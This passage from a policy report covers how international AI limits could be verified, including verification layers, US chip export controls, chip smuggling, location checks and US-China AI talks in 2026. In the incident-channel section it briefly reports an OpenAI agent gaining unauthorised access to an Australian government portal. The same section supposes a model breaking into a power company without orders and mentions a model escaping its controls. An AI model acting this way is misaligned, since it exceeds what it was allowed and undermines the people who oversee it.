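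Five years is also a long time for this technology. Someone would have to design the devices, persuade both governments to trust them, and install them everywhere they are needed, while the number of chips kept growing. Harack and colleagues make their forecast conditional on political will, and it includes no estimate of when the five years might start.

### Six ways to catch the same cheat

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely less on any one design. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts about monitoring projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Verifiers would have to do four things: confirm that declared work happened as the operator described, test whether it obeyed the rules, account for all the computing at known sites, and look for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification,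 each of which might do the whole job if fully developed:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Clearest view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can go onto existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can go onto existing chips | Probably need a trusted cluster for analysis |
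| Whistleblower programmes | Available soon, with precedents | Depend on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | May need no consent | Hard for third parties to verify |

Light monitoring of a leading state would rely only on the last of the six verification layers and whatever information whistleblowers managed to get out. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to the six layers.

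Several weak layers of verification can still provide good protection if they fail independently. In a hypothetical case where each of six layers has an even chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time, compared with 50% for national intelligence alone. But a government that kept a project to a small, loyal and isolated staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. If those three layers always failed at the same time, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6%. An extra layer therefore adds less protection if the tactic that defeats the other layers also defeats it.

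In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, group the options differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and interviews seem to belong to the first group, FlashProve to the second and network gateways to the third. The researchers treat the three as complementary and say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

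Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn a broad goal into a checkable claim. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by a group that builds verification tools, gives two examples of such claims: that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests, and that training is following agreed code and data. A state can let others check claims like these and still withhold a great deal, since a verifier can confirm which model is running without owning a copy of it.

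Verifying a claim about training compute may reveal little about safety, since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Testing the model directly might reveal more, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes evaluating frontier systems as a difficult problem that slower progress might help to solve. It also suggests asking developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use of AI is safe. Airlines and oil companies already provide these.

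### Experts, prototypes and a determined state

The main feasibility studies agree that governments could verify limits on large-scale AI if they invested in the technology, but the studies are not independent because their contributors overlap. Aaron Scher co-wrote one and contributed to the Oxford report. Miles Brundage also contributed to the Oxford report and co-wrote the six-layer study. Experts who work on verification may be more hopeful about it than others, and they can judge whether a design has an obvious flaw more easily than whether a large intelligence service would find a hidden one.

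Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers solve several open problems. These include building suitable network taps, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters, and checking that an operator has not designed its code to fool the tests. Their research was unclassified, so it could not draw on what governments know about defeating such equipment.

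The prototypes provide firmer evidence because researchers measured the errors, but in each case the people who built the detector also chose the disguises. The H200 study held back each disguise, which is a fairer test than most, and one of the four still brought detection below 99%. A state could try hundreds of disguises in private, keep the one that worked best and save it for when it mattered. The 99% is therefore the detection rate for the disguises the researchers tried, not the probability of catching China or the United States.

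That probability also depends on the sites that verifiers do not know about. The gateway design does not cover hidden data centres, and a sensor can monitor a chip only if someone has attached it. Experts can estimate how hard it would be to hide 8,000 chips, but as far as anyone knows, no leading state has tried to hide that many under an AI agreement while another state searched for them.

Governments could learn more by giving independent teams money and time to try to defeat the equipment, and by running pilot schemes in working data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend both. Daley wants joint tests to begin early, but their results would need careful reading, because a government that found a way to fool its rival's sensors would have a good reason to report that they worked.

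## Chip export controls as monitoring of other states

US chip export controls are the closest existing arrangement to a regime in which a leading state monitors others without being monitored itself. The United States decides who may buy advanced AI chips, sets conditions for the data centres that house them, and sends officials to check compliance.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the main controls on October 7, 2022 and expanded them a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They also reach chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which is why they bind TSMC in Taiwan. Before a sale, an exporter has to establish:

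1. how powerful the chip is;
2. which country it is going to;
3. where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters;
4. what the buyer will use it for, and who else will have access to it.

The answers determine whether the exporter needs a licence and how BIS will treat the application. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", but it may approve a sale with conditions under case-by-case review.

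BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

American officials can visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the chips arrive. BIS has no right of entry, and in China its checks need the government's cooperation. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, a company whose government blocks a check for 60 days can lose easy access to American goods, and after another 60 days it can go on a blacklist.

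Data centre operators can also accept closer monitoring in return for easier purchases. In 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres, as the trade-law notice *Export License Exception Expanded* describes. An operator that meets strict physical security and cybersecurity requirements can receive chips under a general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment. Participants must let American officials review their sites, an intrusive form of verification that private companies accept because they want the chips.

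### The three tiers of the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to turn these controls into a worldwide system. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s, outside the special authorisations |
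| 3 | China and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

Companies could exceed the caps if they obtained validated status, which required security measures and regular reports to BIS. A validated company headquartered in tier 1 could put up to 7% of its total AI computing power in any one tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A validated company from tier 2 could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the national cap.

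The rule also introduced worldwide controls on the weights of the most advanced models, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. It exempted weights that developers had already published.

The tiers resembled NPT+ in that the leading state allocated the technology, its allies faced few restrictions, and other countries got access in return for security and reporting. But the caps would not have kept tier 2 countries from building capable models. At 40% efficiency, 50,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of compute used to train 2024's strongest systems, in about six days. The caps would mainly have kept the largest clusters from moving abroad, and Washington would have learned from the reports where the chips were.

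Most companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that industry and American partners and allies had protested. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Nobody therefore knows whether tier 2 governments would have tolerated the caps, but the objections began before any country had reached one.

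### What applies in December 2026

The replacement is a patchwork. Its newest part is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19.

| Buyer | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, for an Nvidia H200 or weaker | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Buyers in China, for stronger chips | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese companies' operations in other countries | Presumption of denial |
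| Data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence, case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer's ultimate headquarters are in the United States and the exporter reports the sale |
| Much of the Middle East and Central Asia | Licence, with exceptions |
| The Emirati government and approved companies | No licence |
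| Data centres in the United States with American owners and customers | No export control |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the Chinese market to H200-class chips in January. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

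The laboratory tests are a good example of verification that doesn't require the other side to reveal secrets, since they happen in the United States before the chips leave. The list of remote users is weaker because it depends on what the Chinese buyer chooses to disclose. BIS reserves the right to confirm the list by any suitable method, but an American official would find it hard to learn who is logging in to a server in Shenzhen.

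Remote access was also the main gap in the earlier controls. A Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. The November rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. That is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The H100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit covers linked data centres as well as single sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one training job across several connected buildings. It does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence.

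To apply the rule, a data centre must find out who owns its customers and how much computing power they use. BIS thus relies on foreign companies to do its monitoring. It has also warned their governments that tolerating evasion may lead to import restrictions or tighter licensing. But a customer can hide behind a shell company, and the rule provides no technical means of identifying the real owner. A Chinese company could also run a finished model at several unconnected sites, each below the limit, because each site can answer users' requests on its own.

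The United Arab Emirates has much better access to advanced chips than it would have had under the diffusion rule. Since July, its government and approved companies have been able to buy them without a licence, which BIS (2026) links to a May 2025 cooperation agreement. The United States made similar exceptions to its nuclear policy for India, Israel and Pakistan.

### How to check where a chip is

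As of December 5, no US law requires AI chips to report their location, but Congress may soon pass one, the Chip Security Act. It is among three bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the three bills on December 3. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that another of the bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Those chips are one generation ahead of the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip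 exports* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including audits on site and location checks by signal. A signal check could work like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it alone holds, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

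Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds from a chip that should be in southern Malaysia, the chip is within 300 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts its key.

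The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing. Three companies that support the bill develop the tracking technology, so both sides have a stake in whether it is considered feasible.

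In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, criticizes the committee's version of the bill for allowing "periodic on-site audits or inventories" without requiring surprise visits. An owner who knows the inspection date can bring missing chips back or borrow someone else's. Random or short-notice inspections, as in nuclear safeguards, would make that harder. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply only to chips that go abroad.

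Like an inventory, a location check cannot show what a chip is computing, and it reveals little beyond the chip's location. Buyers may not believe that. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American calls for location tracking. A government that suspects a chip can be used for spying has a reason to refuse it, even if the suspicion is wrong.

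### An accord among suppliers, and China's own list

The United States has also sought other suppliers' cooperation. In mid-November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were to sign a week later. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten original signatories, not nine.

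The signatories promised to identify critical infrastructure that China could interfere with, and to protect AI technology that would give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. The accord creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), so it is much looser than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The nine countries that signed with the United States did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML have their headquarters.

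On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

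Each country's export controls focus on what it can withhold. The United States controls hardware and is extending its controls to remote use, while China would control know-how but not remote use. If both systems became strict, the two leading states would together control much of what a newcomer needs, as the superpowers once did with nuclear technology. But each country's controls are aimed largely at the other, and neither has offered to let the other see what it keeps at home.

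### What smuggling shows about light monitoring

Chip smuggling is a rare test of how well light monitoring catches deliberate evasion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Such estimates are uncertain because analysts have to infer the size of the trade from incomplete evidence.

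Prosecutions cover a small part of it. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet. At the price in MIRI's draft, where 16 H100s cost about $500,000, that would buy

2,500,000,000 / 31,250 = 80,000

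H100s, or 12% of Epoch AI's median. The share is only a rough guide because the charges are allegations, servers contain more than AI chips, and prosecutors may know of shipments they have not taken to court.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If even a quarter of them did, the case would be larger than the one prosecutors brought in March. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

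American agencies had sales records, export licences and the threat of prison, yet if Epoch AI's median estimate is about right, they failed to stop hundreds of thousands of chips. Customs records and paperwork alone would therefore be a poor way to verify that a leading state had stopped adding to its computing power. The failure is weaker evidence against a treaty that puts inspectors in data centres, because inspectors might notice the extra chips when they arrived.

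### Have the controls slowed China?

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Export controls probably contributed to this difference, since Chinese companies were willing to pay smugglers for chips they could not buy legally. However, American companies also spend far more on data centres, so the controls do not explain all of the difference.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It combined scores from many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long Chinese models took to reach each American record. This method tracks the gap well but does not isolate the effect of the controls, which would require knowing how far behind Chinese models would have been if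 China could have bought chips freely.

Chinese developers have also adapted to the controls. The 2022 rule restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. BIS closed this gap in 2023. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek then trained one of the best models of its day on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using software its engineers had written to work around the slower connections. Because the restriction left the chips nearly as fast, it required extra engineering but did not prevent DeepSeek from training the model.

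The present rules may let China narrow the hardware gap. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive as many as 500,000, or three quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Washington would at least know how many of these chips had gone to which buyers, which it does not know for smuggled chips or for many of the chips Huawei makes.

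### Further states and downloadable models

The controls now do little to keep advanced AI from countries other than China and the rest of the embargoed group. BIS chose the five newly restricted countries because chips sent there might end up elsewhere, not because it feared that Thailand or Brazil would develop weapons. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Promoting exports in this way conflicts with non-proliferation, as it did for the suppliers of nuclear reactors.

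Models that anyone can download further reduce what denial can achieve, and many of the best are Chinese. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as an alternative.

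If companies in the country with the most compute find these models worth using, developers in poorer countries have even more reason to. Running one takes little hardware. With one byte for each parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them could hold the model:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes.

No proposed regime would routinely inspect a server that small. Chip controls can still make it hard for a country to train the next model or run thousands of copies of the current one. But once a leading state's company has published a model, the controls can only limit how widely people use it. China's draft rules would not recall models that are already public.

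### Time for what?

Supporters of the controls mainly want to preserve America's lead in AI. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, welcomed the November rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". A lead could reduce the danger from American AI development if companies spent the extra months testing their systems, but none of the rules requires them to. The rules govern exports and access by foreign companies, and do not limit what American laboratories may train at home.

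The controls could be more useful alongside a pact that did limit the leaders. In Gan's model of a pause, slower growth in China's stock of chips would lengthen the response window and make the pause easier to enforce. This is the best argument that controls give more time for safety, but it depends on a pact that does not exist and that China would have to sign while remaining behind.

Critics reply that the controls shorten the time in which they can work. Chinese customers who cannot rely on Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei, and those sales fund better chips. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, as reported by InternetUA, think China could lead the world in large language models by 2030 despite the restrictions. That forecast is about models, not chips, and Huawei's small output suggests that replacing Nvidia will take years. But each time a Chinese chip replaces an American one, the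 United States loses a sale it could track. The controls may therefore reduce the dependence on American chips that makes them effective.

Export controls may also make cooperation harder. In July, Beijing denounced the bills now heading for the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Governments issue such statements routinely, so this is weak evidence of lasting damage. A more serious problem is that China could reasonably see an American request to count its chips as an attempt to find smuggled ones or choose the next target for sanctions. An agreement might need an amnesty for chips that entered China illegally, so that no one is punished for declaring them.

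Without one, the owners would have a strong reason to leave those chips off the register. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock is more than 80 times the 8,000 chips that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

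## What leading states have agreed to and refused

In 2026 the leaders of the United States and China met three times and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Nothing the two countries have published gives either one the right to inspect chips, data centres or companies in the other.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. The dialogue stalled after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

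### The May summit in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods but does not mention AI. The *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention it either. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

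American officials had been more specific in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on these talks, promised a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". According to the Fudan University analysis, Bessent's version shifts attention from what the two states do to a threat they share.

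At the same summit, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and confirmed their goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Bessent's protocol would extend that cooperation to AI. This would be a small step towards the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman consider central to the nuclear regime.

A serious effort to keep strong models from criminals and terrorists would require both governments to restrict companies that release downloadable models. Neither has promised to do so, and China's draft export rules would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

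### The incident channel agreed in September

On September 20, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. The US officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented the idea as a way to communicate and did not call it a treaty. Greer said controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen that subject. China's account of the talks listed AI among the topics but contained no response to the proposal.

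China had accepted a version of it by the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on September 25. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
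| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish one for AI incidents |

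"Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. The difference hardly matters in a plan to exchange views, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because researchers such as those at MIRI reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, a rule about "SI incidents" might apply to no existing system.

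Neither text defines an incident or includes the American proposal's threshold, a national security event. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and nothing published so far settles whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar case. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have also not said who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

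Notification is easier to trust when the other side can check it. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Satellites could detect the launches, so each side could tell if the other had failed to give notice. Many AI incidents happen inside a company and leave no trace that a foreign government could observe. If a government sends no notice, it may have had nothing to report, or it may have hidden an incident.

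Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a serious incident about once every two years, and that its rival starts out thinking it equally likely that the country will report every incident or none. An honest country would have nothing to report in a given year with a probability of

e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

After one silent year, the rival should lower its estimate that the country is honest from 50% to

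0.61 / (0.61 + 1) ≈ 38%.

After five years of silence, the estimate would be about 8%. The rival would therefore learn little from silence at first, and would later hold it against an honest country that had fewer incidents than expected.

Honest reporting also carries a security risk, because a rival could learn something about what a model can do from an account of how it escaped its controls. The most alarming incidents would probably reveal the most. Inspection involves the same trade-off between transparency and security, but reporting would be a milder case.

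The channel should work best for incidents that the other side will notice anyway. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington would urgently want to explain that it had not attacked China, and a ready line to the right official would help, provided that someone answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese list of September outcomes includes a plan for a military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests that this problem remains.

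Both governments also limited expectations. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject of super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Three days after the visit, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

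### The November pledge on military decisions

Before the leaders met again, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Learning how a rival tests its models is useful and fairly safe, but it does not reveal how the models performed on those tests.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that the pledge covers "any military decisions" and that it bars AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". The first description would include a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

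China's official account contains no such pledge. According to the Xinhua report in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's statement, but it is a general aim that Xi urged on both sides, and the report does not describe it as agreed. The joint decision it records is to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

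Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. The pledge would be very hard to verify. Evidence that an officer approved a strike would be in the attacker's internal records, and an officer could follow the rule while exercising almost no judgment. Someone who approves 600 machine recommendations an hour has six seconds for each. To check compliance, a rival would need access to command systems, which any state would be extremely reluctant to open.

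On the same day, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but does not mention AI. Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

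China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, so it could object to limits on AI for the same reason. A cap that applied equally to every training run would answer this objection better than a freeze on each country's stock of chips.

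Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a session of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's response to an American chip test

Governments give up little by making summit statements, so these are weak evidence of what they would accept. The 18 experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed could judge whether a monitoring system would work, but they could not commit Washington or Beijing to it. A government's choice is stronger evidence when it has to give something up. China faced such a choice in 2026, when the United States offered it chips on condition that an American laboratory test them first.

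By the May summit, the US Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The total, as many as 750,000 chips, would have equaled over 40% of China's existing stock of AI compute. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, according to the Fudan University analysis, and in November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders".

The Fudan analysis gives several reasons for China's caution. The licence terms sent a share of the revenue to the US government, and Beijing wanted to build its own chip industry. Chinese officials and companies also worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they were in the United States for the required testing. Beijing also believed that accepting tests only one side could demand would mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

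The episode shows that a test can meet resistance even when it exposes none of the receiving country's secrets. It does not prove that China refused inspection as such, because nobody can say how much each reason mattered. A joint laboratory, or a right for China to test American hardware in return, would answer the objection about authority and perhaps the one about tampering.

China's record elsewhere is similar. It accepts foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member. China and the United States also signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Neither has ratified it and it has never entered into force, but both host stations in its monitoring network, and every signatory can use the data. Both leading states have therefore accepted foreign-designed sensors on their territory when everyone else did too. However, these sensors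 detect explosions and reveal far less about a country's economy and armed forces than a meter in a data centre would.

Foreign data centre operators in the American programme for validated users have accepted more scrutiny by opening their sites to review. But the American officials who review them check whether chips are reaching China, and have no mandate to look for dangerous training runs.

### Declarations by other states

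On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

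The Paris Call goes further than the US-China dialogue in one respect by including outside testing, which is a form of inspection. However, the words "where appropriate" let those being tested decide when to allow it. Because several leading developers have joined, the Call could still produce useful experience of how outsiders can test a frontier model without taking its secrets, but it cannot reassure the United States and China about each other.

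At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. China's absence from the 2026 call might mean that it will endorse principles but not testing. It might equally reflect who organised the call or how few countries joined.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year would be very fast for an agreement with inspections. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, even though they could build on 15 years of inspections under the treaty it replaced. Guterres also cannot impose a framework. General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind members, and the United States and China can each veto a binding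 resolution in the Security Council.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China favours a leading role for the UN, where most members are developing countries that want what China says it will share. That position is compatible with verification but does not commit China to it.

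States other than the two leaders have asked for a say in AI governance as well as access to the technology. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and only seven belonged to all of them. That July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military uses and neither with the power to inspect.

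This is a difficult starting point for NPT+, because it mainly offers access to models as compensation, while the resolution on capacity called for domestic skills and infrastructure. Giving outsiders a seat on the body that interprets the rules might be easier for the leaders than sharing hardware, but it would give outsiders some say over the leaders' own conduct, which the United States has resisted.

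### Pressure from the industry

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. People who disagree about when to use such tools can still support the request to develop them. Research teams working on network gateways and chip sensors need similar support, since most of their designs are still prototypes or plans.

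The signatories were self-selected, so the letter does not measure what AI workers in general think. It may still matter to verification, because whistleblowing and staff interviews are two of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. An American laboratory would find it harder to organise a secret violation if many of its employees had publicly supported restraint. Chinese employees would probably take a greater risk by speaking out, so these layers could be better at detecting American violations than Chinese ones.

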